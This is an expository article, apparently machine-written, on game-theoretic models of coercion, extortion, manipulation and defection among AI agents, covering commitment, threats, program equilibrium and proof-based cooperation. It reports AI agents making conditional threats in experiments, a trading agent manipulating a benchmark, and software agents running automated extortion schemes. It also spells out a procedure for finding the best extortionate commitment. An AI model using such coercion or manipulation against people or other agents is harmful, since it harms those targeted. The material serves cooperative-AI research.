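# Game-theoretic models of coercion, manipulation and defection among AI agents

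## Payoffs, equilibria, and what counts as coercion, manipulation and defection

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one agent depends on what other agents choose. AI safety researchers use it to work out what may happen when AI agents with different goals interact. One agent may threaten another, mislead it, steer what it learns, or stop cooperating for its own gain. An AI agent is a program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of a person or a firm. Many recent experiments use language-model agents, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, picks the actions. The same mathematics applies to people, firms and armies. To apply it, researchers must list what each agent can do and assign a number to how good each outcome is for each agent.

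### One table

That number is the agent's payoff. The agents in a game are its players, and a player's strategy is a complete plan for what it will do at every point where it might have to move, including points that play never reaches. Threats depend on what a player would do at those unreached points. In the simplest games, two players each move once, at the same time, so a strategy is a single move and a small table describes the whole game.

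Suppose two agents, Row and Column, share a job. Each can cooperate by doing its part, or defect by saving its effort for something else. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row either way, so it is a dominant strategy. The same is true for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

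A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player that switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player that switches to defection alone raises its payoff from 3 to 5. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and a game can have several. Sometimes an equilibrium exists only if the players randomise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive who must cross one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The fugitive needs to randomise because a pursuer who can predict the choice of bridge can wait there and kill the fugitive.

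A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one, but going from a single defection (5, 0) to mutual cooperation (3, 3) is not, because the defector loses 2. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses a common definition of "conflict" as any outcome where a Pareto improvement is possible, in a game where the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. By this definition, mutual defection is conflict but, oddly, a single defection is not, because any change that helps the exploited agent makes the exploiter worse off.

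The joint payoff, the sum over all agents, reflects the harm from defection by falling from 6 under mutual cooperation to 5 after one defection and 2 after two. But adding payoffs assumes that they share a unit. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by ten leaves the game strategically unchanged, yet Column's lone defection now raises the sum from 33 to 50. Adding payoffs is fairly safe when they are money or points on a common task. In other cases, the modeller has chosen how much each agent's gains count.

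An agent's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Row gets at least 1 if it defects but could get 0 if it cooperates, so its security level is 1. An agent under pressure can always guarantee itself this amount, which limits what any threat can extract from it, even when the same two agents interact repeatedly.

### What each kind of behaviour changes

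Coercion changes another agent's choice by attaching a penalty to the options the coercer does not want it to take. Manipulation changes another agent's choice by influencing what it believes or how it learns, while leaving its real options unchanged. An agent defects when it changes its own contribution for private gain, departing from a course that would be jointly better. Defection need not influence anyone else's choice.

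Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, draw similar distinctions for language-model agents, based on how each kind of influence enters the target's decision. Coercion works by threatening and imposing losses. Deception, a form of manipulation, supplies false premises. Persuasion supplies arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. They argue that an agent can be threatened even if it cannot suffer, because it has tasks to finish, tools it depends on and performance scores to maintain, and another agent can put all of these at risk.

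The table above shows how coercion, manipulation and defection differ. Suppose a third party fines every defector 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, as it would be with any fine above 2. The fine is coercion by the definition just given, and it raises the joint payoff from 2 to 6. Thomas Hobbes made a similar case for the state in the seventeenth century, arguing that people need a power that punishes promise-breakers because otherwise it is too risky to keep a promise first. So calling something coercion does not settle whether it does harm.

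Manipulation, on the other hand, does not work in the original table. Column's best move is to defect whatever it expects Row to do, so a false promise to cooperate changes nothing, even if Column believes it. A lie helps the liar only when the target's best choice depends on something the target cannot check, such as the condition of a used car that only the seller knows. Such situations are common in markets. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent, learning by trial and error to maximise its profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders about the state of the market.

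A defection, or departure from the agreed course, is destructive when it raises the defector's own payoff, *u*, and lowers the joint payoff, *U*. The first defection in the table raises *u* from 3 to 5 and lowers *U* from 6 to 5. If the exploited agent then defects in return, it gains 1 and lowers *U* by 3, a larger loss than the first defection caused. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 7, a lone defection would raise *U* to 7, so it would still be exploitation but would not be destructive. In games where all outcomes have the same joint payoff, such as poker, agents can take from one another but cannot reduce the total.

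### Where the definitions blur

Threats and offers are both conditional proposals of the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." They differ in whether refusing would leave the target worse off than a baseline, the situation the target would otherwise be in. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat, because a victim who refuses ends up worse off than normal. A travel agent selling a holiday makes an offer, since a customer who won't pay gets no holiday but is no worse off than before. In a formal model, the natural baseline is the payoff the target would have had if the other agent had proposed nothing.

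That fails when the normal state of affairs is itself a wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay still frames the subject, imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for some service. This is an offer relative to what usually happens, which Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls the statistical baseline, but a threat relative to how anyone ought to treat a person, which he calls the moral baseline. The same problem could arise with software if an agent that has jammed a rival's data feed for weeks proposes to stop for a fee. A payoff table can't settle whether that is an offer or a threat, because the modeller has already decided by choosing where the game starts.

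Nozick also required that the target find the threat credible and comply partly because of it, so a failed threat is only attempted coercion. Other philosophers count failed threats as coercion too, which is reasonable for anyone studying damage, because a threat may be carried out when the target refuses. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects to accounts based on threats and pressure on the will, and defines coercion as the use of a large advantage in power to constrain what someone else can do. On this view, an agent that revoked a rival's access to its tools without making any demand could be coercing it. Under the definition in terms of costs and choices, the same act would be force rather than coercion.

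The line between manipulation and honest argument is harder to draw. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts the way the person decides (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). People can do this with true statements, so truthfulness is not a reliable test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by recounting real, recent crashes.

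Carroll and colleagues define manipulation differently, with human targets in mind, along four dimensions: whether the system has an incentive to influence the target, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. Covertness is the main way to tell manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Influence is persuasion if the person notices it and assents, coercion if they notice it and do not assent, and manipulation if they do not notice it. This definition handles the plane crashes well, but it excludes nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulative even though they happen in full view. It also fits awkwardly with game theory, because an equilibrium normally assumes that each player knows the others' strategies. If manipulation must be covert, many standard models of misleading communication no longer contain any.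 The broader definition, based on beliefs and learning, still allows for manipulation in those models, but it requires a separate judgment about whether a given influence was fair.

Intent raises a similar difficulty. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats intent as the central dispute in defining deception, and prefers a definition based on causal effects, which researchers can test without assuming that an AI model has mental states. Game theorists don't need that assumption either. They define deception as a strategy for shifting an opponent's beliefs when one side knows more than the other. But they assume the strategist is rational. If a language-model agent makes a false statement because of a fault in its training, a model of strategic deception doesn't explain the statement, even if it happens to benefit the agent.

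### Threats that nobody carries out

Suppose agents A and B each start with a payoff of 3. A demands 1 from B and threatens to reduce B's payoff by 2 if B refuses. Carrying out the threat would also reduce A's own payoff by 1.

| What happens | A | B | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pays | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B refuses and A lets it go | 3 | 3 | 6 |

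Suppose A's strategy is to punish a refusal and B's is to pay. If B alone switched to refusing, its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. If A alone dropped the punishment from its plan, it would gain nothing, since B pays anyway. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which B pays because A would punish a refusal, and A never actually punishes anyone.

If B refuses anyway, A gets 2 by punishing and 3 by letting the matter go, so it should let the matter go. The Nash test doesn't rule out the threat because A never has to carry it out if B pays. "B refuses, A lets it go" is also an equilibrium, and a B that thinks one step ahead should prefer it. Theorists therefore often apply a stricter test, subgame perfection, to games with several moves. A's threat fails this test, which requires each plan to be the best one available from every point onward, including points that play doesn't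 reach.

A threat is credible if the target has reason to believe the other agent will carry it out after a refusal. A could make its threat credible by having a reputation to protect, by coming to enjoy punishing the target, or by commitment, a binding restriction on its own later actions. The textbook example of commitment is Hernán Cortés, who is supposed to have burnt his ships on landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat and the Aztecs could see this. With a conditional commitment, one that depends on what the other side does, A would similarly bind itself to punish the target if the target refused.

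The example also shows why an analysis of any such model should cover both who gains and whether the total payoff shrinks. When B pays, A gains 1, B loses 1 and the joint payoff stays at 6. When B refuses and A really has bound itself to carry out the threat, both end up worse off than they started and the joint payoff falls by half. A model in which the target knows everything and always gives way will therefore make extortion look like only a transfer. Extortion destroys value when the model includes error, private information or a target that has bound itself to refuse.

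### Why alignment does not remove the problem, and what is special about AI

These problems can persist even when each agent is well aligned, meaning that it pursues what people want it to pursue. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example based on the Traveler's Dilemma, a game from economics. Two agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, a whole number from 0 to 7. People care only about the quality of the service, which equals that of its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus: 4 if its part is the worse one, 2 if the parts are equal, and 0 if its part is better.

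If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6 while the other stays at 7, it gets 6 plus 4, or 10. From any equal choice above zero, an agent gains 1 point by dropping one level. Unequal choices are not stable either, because the agent with the better part can always gain by dropping to the other's level. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where each agent gets 2 and people get a worthless service, although nobody has threatened or lied to anyone.

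A bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 is too large for the agents to count as almost perfectly aligned, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding quality levels would fix that. On a scale from 0 to 7,000, the same bonus is negligible and the argument still holds. It is less clear how far down so many levels real agents would go, though Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that optimize only their own payoff to reach the bottom. They also offer a second, perhaps more realistic, interpretation of the game, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with its own group of people and the two groups want slightly different things.

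All of that applies to people too, but developers can copy software at almost no cost, so an AI agent, unlike a person, may often face a near-copy of itself. Two exact copies in the same position in the prisoner's dilemma will make the same choice, so they either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 each. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what it indicates about the world, conclude that such an agent should cooperate. Causal decision theorists, who count only what the act brings about, answer that the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's, so defecting still earns 1 or 2 points more. Conitzer and Oesterheld leave the dispute open.

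Agents can also, in principle, read each other's code, and so verify a promise or threat that a human could only assert. Hammond and colleagues see this as a new source of trust, though they add that most of the results are still theoretical. Agents that keep training after deployment adapt to one another, which gives each a reason to consider how its actions will affect what the others learn. Agents also act fast, and handing decisions to them could increase the speed and scale of conflict, but could also help settle it. If the ability to attack computer systems grows faster than the ability to defend them, threats to cut off a rival agent's resources will become easier to make.

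The ability to make binding commitments can help both an extortionist and its target. An agent whose code binds it to punish refusal can make a demand that its target has to take seriously. The target can likewise bind itself never to give in, as governments try to do when they declare that they won't negotiate with terrorists. Which of them does better may depend on who commits first.

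## Extortion by the player who commits first

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, work out how much a player can gain by committing before the others do. In their main example, Row picks top or bottom, Column picks left or right, and Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Column plays left, because left gives it 2 instead of 0 against top and 3 instead of 1 against bottom. Row can work this out, so it plays top, which it prefers against left. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore top and left, where each player gets 2.

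Column prefers the outcome bottom and left, where it gets 3, but it can't reach that outcome by committing to a single move. If it commits to left, Row still answers with top, and if it commits to right, Row answers with bottom and Column gets only 1. Column does a little better by committing to randomise. If it commits to playing left three times in four, Row expects 1.5 from either move, and if Row then chooses bottom, Column averages 2.5.

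To get the full 3, Column needs a conditional commitment to play right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it plays bottom. Column has gained 1, Row has lost 1, and the joint payoff is still 4. But if Row plays top anyway and Column keeps its commitment, both get 0.

In this model, Column first commits to a rule for replying to Row's move. Row sees the rule and moves, and Column then replies as the rule specifies.

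### Finding the best commitment

For two players, Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best conditional commitment in any such table:

1. Take the outcome that pays the committing player most, and promise to play its part in that outcome if the target does too.
2. For every other move the target could make, threaten the reply that leaves the target with the least.
3. If no other move now pays the target more than the promised outcome, stop.
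4. Otherwise go to the committing player's next-best outcome and try again.

For Column, the procedure stops at the first attempt. Column's best outcome is bottom and left, and it can enforce this by threatening to play right if Row deviates, which would give Row 0 instead of the 1 it gets by complying. For Row, the procedure takes longer. Row's best outcome is bottom and right, which gives Row 3 and Column 1, but Column can switch to left and get at least 2 whatever Row does. Row therefore has to settle for top and left, the outcome it would have got anyway. Committing first still helps Row, because it gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get if Column committed first.

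The procedure fails only when the target can do better on its own, so the committing player gets its best outcome among those that give the target at least its security level. This is the highest payoff the target can guarantee itself by picking a definite move. Randomising doesn't protect the target if the other side sees the move before replying. Row's security level here is 1, which it gets by playing bottom, and Column's extortion leaves it with exactly 1.

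Harrenstein and colleagues interpret the resulting rule as one promise plus a number of threats. The importance of the promise and the threats depends on the game. In the game above, the promise is redundant because Column wants to play left once Row has played bottom. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the promise is necessary. Column would most like to exploit a cooperating Row, but that would leave Row with 0, and Row can always get 1 by defecting. Column's next-best outcome is mutual cooperation, which it can secure by committing to cooperate if Row cooperates and defect if Row defects. Column would defect against a defector anyway, so it only has to bind itself to pass up the 5 it could take once Row has cooperated. The joint payoff rises from 2 to 6, so the same tactic can be used for extortion in one game and produce cooperation in another.

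In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling had already described a game that needs both parts. In his example, Row makes the commitment.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Ordinary play gives top and left, where Row gets 2 and Column gets 5. Row wants Column to switch to right, so it threatens to answer left with bottom, which would cut Column's payoff to 1. The threat alone isn't enough, because Row would be tempted to play bottom even if Column switched, leaving Column with nothing. Row must also promise to answer right with top. Column then chooses between 1 and 4 and plays right. Row's payoff rises from 2 to 4, Column's falls from 5 to 4, and the joint payoff rises from 7 to 8. Schelling compares this to catching spies, where a state that threatens to hunt them relentlessly must also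 promise them immunity if they come forward. He concludes that threats and promises are best seen as two aspects of a single tactic, selective and conditional commitment.

### Why the standard theory calls the threat incredible

Suppose Row moves before Column in the first game, and Column merely announces that it will answer top with right. This threat fails subgame perfection, the stricter test from the previous section, because Column would do better to play left once Row has played top. Reinhard Selten made this argument in 1965, and game theorists call such threats incredible.

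Harrenstein and colleagues don't dispute the logic. They point out that Column's plan in this game and its conditional commitment are the same mathematical object, a rule that gives a reply to each of Row's moves. The difference is when the rule becomes fixed. If Column can bind itself before Row moves, choosing the rule is the first move in a larger game. They prove that extortions are exactly what one finds by reasoning backwards from the last move of that larger game, as long as an indifferent player breaks ties in favour of those who committed earlier. If each player has ten moves, a player in the larger game has ten billion conditional commitments to choose from, while the procedure above has to check at most a hundred outcomes.

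*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) traces Selten's interest in commitment, and hence his test, to Schelling's book. In 1964, Selten noted that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises, and that game theorists of the time assumed those questions away.

The extortion therefore works only if the commitment holds. Schelling suggests thinking of a commitment as a penalty that a player imposes on itself for backing down. In the first game, Column gains 2 by backing down after Row has played top, so the penalty must be larger than 2. With a smaller penalty, Column would still back down, and Row would know this. A player can create such a penalty by staking its reputation, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the decision to someone who is paid to carry out the threat and doesn't bear the resulting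 loss. It can also remove the option of backing down altogether, like a driver who goes too fast to stop. Harrenstein and colleagues add that a software agent is committed to whatever its code specifies if nobody can reprogram it during the interaction.

If the target believes a threat, it works as long as complying is better for the target than refusing, even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more. Schelling therefore rejects the condition in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. In the first game, refusal lowers Row's payoff by only 1 and Column's by 3 compared with complying, and the extortion still works. Schelling's example is someone who threatens to shoot himself all over another person's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast.

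Language-model agents make conditional threats, though how often depends on the model. In the coercion experiments by Smith and colleagues, 54% of all transcripts contained such threats, and the share for individual attacking models ranged from none to nearly all. A model's response to threats may also depend on its instructions. One prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instructs the model to ignore bluffs and always give in to highly effective threats, which is roughly how the target behaves in the theory.

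### When it pays to commit first

Committing first to a fixed move can put a player at a serious disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to an opponent who responds with paper. With conditional commitments, the player who commits first has the advantage, because they can commit to the winning reply to each possible move.

Harrenstein and colleagues prove the general result that, in a two-player game with conditional commitments, committing first never gives a player less than committing second. Suppose Row commits first. Row gets at least its security level in the resulting outcome, because it could have committed to the move that guarantees that level. If Column commits first instead, it can promise the same outcome and threaten the harshest reply to any other move, which would hold Row to its security level or less. Row then has no reason to refuse, so Column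 gets at least as much as it did by committing second.

With three players, the result fails. Call the third player Matrix, and suppose that it always has the same payoff as Row. There are only two ways for anyone to get anything:

- If Row plays top and Column plays left, Column gets 1. Row and Matrix get 2 each if Matrix plays right and 0 if it plays left.
- If Row plays bottom and Column plays right, Column gets 2, and Row and Matrix get 1 each, whatever Matrix does.

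Suppose Matrix commits first, then Column, then Row. Column can commit to right, which makes Matrix's choice irrelevant and leaves Matrix with no threat against it. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it plays bottom, and Matrix gets 1. If the order is reversed, Row commits to top. Column then gets 1 from left and 0 from right, so it plays left, and Matrix, moving last, gets 2. Matrix does better by waiting because Row wants the same outcome and can put pressure on Column, which Matrix can't do itself. Going first loses Matrix this advantage because Column then commits before Row.

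Harrenstein and colleagues also show that every game has at least one Pareto-efficient extortion, meaning one whose outcome can't be improved for any player without making another worse off. If an extortion's outcome isn't Pareto-efficient, the committing players can keep all their threats and promise a better outcome that leaves no player worse off. The threats still work because every player gets at least as much by complying as before.

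This guarantee covers only successful extortion, and a Pareto-efficient outcome can have a lower joint payoff than the one it replaced. If Column's payoff of 3 in the first game were 2.5, Column would still gain by extorting Row, from 2 to 2.5, and Row would still fall from 2 to 1. The result would be Pareto-efficient, but the joint payoff would fall from 4 to 3.5. Depending on the payoffs, successful extortion can lower the joint payoff, leave it unchanged or, as in Schelling's game, raise it.

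### What the assumptions hide

The model takes the order of commitment as given, so it leaves out the contest over who commits first, which is worth 1 to each player in the first game. It also leaves out what happens if both commit at once. Each player's rule may then require a reply that the other's forbids, or both players may carry out their threats.

It also hides the target's best defence, which is to commit first itself. If Row is already bound to play top, Column's threat can't change Row's move and would only ensure that both get 0. Several of the other defences Schelling lists involve giving up an ability. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff, because a robber gains nothing by threatening people who can't open it. A compulsory secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted. A target can also make itself impossible to reach, but it must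 do so before the threatener commits, because missing the message doesn't release the sender from a threat that is already binding.

The model also assumes that commitments are absolutely binding and cover every possible move. Harrenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this may be implausible in some situations, but they want to understand the ideal case first. The assumption leaves out what a player must give up to become committed, and what happens after a threat has failed. Schelling observes that both sides would then like to undo the commitment but disagree about how, since different ways lead to different outcomes. If a commitment is incomplete and leaves room for judgement about what counts as a refusal, both sides will have an interest in finding that no refusal has occurred, and the target may count on this in advance.

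Finally, the model assumes that both players know all the payoffs. Suppose Row's payoff from complying is −1 instead of 1, perhaps because it would lose the trust of its other partners. Row would then rather refuse and get 0 than comply. If Column knows this, it makes no threat and both get 2, so Row benefits from having a worse option. Schelling gives this as an example of how a weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. If Column doesn't know, it makes the threat, Row refuses, and both get 0.

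A threatener may go ahead even when it knows this could happen. If Row refuses with probability *q*, Column expects 3(1 − *q*) from the threat, which is more than the 2 it gets without one if *q* is below one third. At *q* = 0.3, the threat raises Column's expected payoff by 0.1, to 2.1, but lowers Row's from 2 to 0.7, so their expected joint payoff falls by 1.2, from 4 to 2.8.

A threatener in this position can do better with a milder threat. Column could commit to answer top with right only slightly more than half the time. Row would then expect slightly less than 1 from playing top, so it would still prefer to comply, but a refusal would destroy only about half the joint payoff on average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) makes the same point about countries deciding whether to mobilise their armies. A country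 that isn't sure what its adversary wants should often commit to retaliate with a probability below one, because a modest risk of war may be enough to deter. The smaller expected loss also makes the threat easier to believe. But it makes threatening worthwhile more often, because Column now gains on average unless Row refuses about half the time.

### Capability and the price of a weapon

So far, the players' moves have been fixed and only their ability to commit has changed. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, asks what happens when one player gains a new move. The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum founded, holds that a person's well-being depends on what they are able to do and not only on what they have. Parikh turns this into a number. An agent *i* in a state of the world *w* has a set *C* of actions, each of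 which leads to a new state, and *v* is how good a state is for that agent. Its capability is the best value it can reach with the actions available, including sequences of them:

*V*(*i*, *w*) = the maximum of *v*(*i*, *f*(*w*)) over all *f* in *C*

Two men with the same income are drinking coffee at home, and both would like to see a film a mile away. One of them is disabled and can get there only with great difficulty. *v* is the same for both, but *V* is lower for the disabled man, though a new bus line could raise it. Measured by *V*, an extra action can never make its owner worse off, since the owner can decline to use it.

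But it can make other people worse off. In Parikh's example, Sona bought a car for $500 and offers it for $600 to Ravi, who values it at $900. If he buys it, Ravi gains $300 and Sona gains $100. Then Ravi gets a gun, and can threaten Sona to make her give him the car for nothing.

| | Ravi | Sona | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi buys the car | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Ravi threatens and Sona gives in | 900 | −500 | 400 |
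| Ravi threatens and Sona refuses | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Threatening is now at least as good for Ravi as buying, whatever Sona does, so Ravi threatens. Sona gives in because losing 500 is better than losing 1,000. The joint payoff stays at 400 because the car still goes to the person who values it more, and the threat only removes the $600 payment. If Sona refuses, the joint payoff falls by 1,400.

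Parikh's remedy is a legal system that punishes threats. To deter Ravi, it must make him expect less from threatening than the 300 he gets from buying. If *P* is the expected penalty, then 900 − *P* < 300, so *P* must be above 600. This 600 is both the price Ravi avoids paying and the amount by which the gun raised his capability. The actual penalty has to be larger than *P* if Ravi might get away with the threat. If the courts punish one threat in four, the penalty must reduce his payoff by more than 2,400.

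The law has to punish the threat itself, even when the threat succeeds. If it punished only the violence that follows a refusal, Ravi would still get the car for nothing if he was bound to carry out his threat, because Sona would give in and there would be no violence to punish. Such a law would help only if it made Ravi back down after a refusal and Sona knew that it would. Parikh's table can't show the difference between these two laws because it treats the threat and its execution as a single move, with a payoff of 0 for Ravi when Sona refuses. It therefore leaves out the question of credibility, which is central for Schelling and Selten.

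The measure of capability also covers only what an agent could reach if nobody else reacted. When others do react, an extra ability can hurt its owner. A bank clerk who could open the vault at any hour, for example, would be a better target for robbers. Parikh does allow that an agent may gain when the law takes an action away from someone else, such as carrying a gun into a school. Disarming Ravi would restore the sale just as well as a penalty would.

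### Extortion by promising a reward

An extortioner doesn't need any ability to punish. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which an outsider demands a fee from one player and threatens otherwise to reward the other player for making a move that is bad for the first player. The paper's example starts from a game with no conflict.

| | Left | Right |
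|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Row prefers bottom and Column prefers right, whatever the other does, and both get 10, the best possible outcome for each. The outsider demands 2 from Row and commits to paying Column 3 for playing left if Row declines. With that reward, left gives Column 11 against bottom, while right still gives 10, so Column would switch and Row would get 6. Row therefore pays the fee, because nothing else then changes and it keeps 8.

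The outsider can charge Row any fee below 4, which is what Row would lose if Column switched. The reward offered to Column must be above 2, which is what Column gives up by switching. If Row pays, the scheme only moves money between the three parties, and their total stays at 20. If Row refuses, Row gets 6, Column gets 11 and the outsider loses 3, for a total of 14. Once Row has refused, the outsider would rather not pay Column, so the scheme depends on a binding commitment, just as an ordinary threat does.

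The outsider's proposal is coercive by the definition in the previous section, because it makes refusing worse for Row. If Row refuses, it ends up with 6, when it would have had 10 if the outsider had stayed away. Ramírez and colleagues call the proposal non-coercive because the extortioner offers only a reward, but it is an offer only to Column, who receives that reward.

Ramírez and colleagues find that 56.25% of games with two players and two moves each are vulnerable to the scheme. These games have exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium, and at least one player gets its best possible outcome there. The most vulnerable are those in which both players get their best outcome, since the outsider can target either one. The scheme fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because paying Column to abandon the equilibrium means paying it to cooperate, which Row would welcome.

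Schelling had noticed that common interests can make a similar kind of extortion possible. He describes two games, one in which neither player can make a useful threat and one in which both want the same outcome. Neither game allows extortion by itself, but a player who faces both at once can threaten to spoil the second unless it gets its way in the first. Schelling's remedy is to give each game to a separate agent whose pay depends only on that game.

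The extortioner can also promise the reward to the victim. Ramírez and colleagues change Column's payoffs a little, so that Column prefers right if Row plays bottom but left if Row plays top. The extortioner demands 2 from Row and commits, if Row refuses, to paying Row 3 for playing top. The bonus gives Row an incentive to play top, Column responds with left, and Row ends up with 7 including the bonus, which is less than the 8 it keeps by paying. About one game in six is vulnerable to this version. Column can run the scheme itself, but it gets 12 if Row pays and only 3 if Row refuses, and a refusal cuts the joint payoff from 20 to 10. Row would be safe if it could commit in advance to turning the bonus down.

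The scheme needs a public game and a believable commitment to pay. Ramírez and colleagues think blockchains supply both. Anyone can see the transactions on these shared ledgers, and smart contracts, programs that run automatically once their conditions are met, can guarantee the reward. Software agents could look for vulnerable games and send demands automatically. The analysis assumes all players are rational and self-interested and know this about one another, so it is less clear how often such demands would succeed in practice.

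It also leaves out counteroffers, which Ramírez and colleagues list as a possible extension. In the first version of the scheme, Column gains only 1 by switching to left, so Row could refuse the fee and pay Column slightly more than 1 to stay with right, which is less than the 2 the outsider demands. But the outsider could respond by promising Column 6 instead of 3. Row would then have to offer Column more than 4, which is more than Row stands to lose. The bigger promise costs the outsider nothing as long as Row pays the fee.

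## Programs that read each other, and commitments that clash

In the models above, one player commits and the others adapt. Two software agents could also commit at the same moment and still respond to each other, because each could read the other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models this as a game in which players choose programs instead of moves. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a move, and the moves determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

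In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. A pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

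Promises that depend on each other can easily become circular. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because they respond to the other program's text, which is fixed before anyone moves, rather than to the other player's move. People can avoid it in the same way. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does, so both spouses hire one and both cooperate.

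### Cooperation without identical code

Exact matching is fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two programmers write the same rule with a different variable name, their programs defect against each other. It would be better to respond to what the other program does than to how it is written.

One way is to search for a proof. A program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. It is hard to see what happens when DupocBot meets its own copy, since each program cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955:

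1. Let S be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.
2. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if S has a short enough proof, then S is true, because DupocBot cooperates whenever it finds such a proof.
3. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
4. So a proof of S exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that the programs still cooperate when they limit the length of the proofs they search, as long as the limit is high enough. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

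Small differences in such rules can matter a lot. CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, looks about as cooperative as DupocBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when the two meet, for a specific proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result with the proof assistant Lean.

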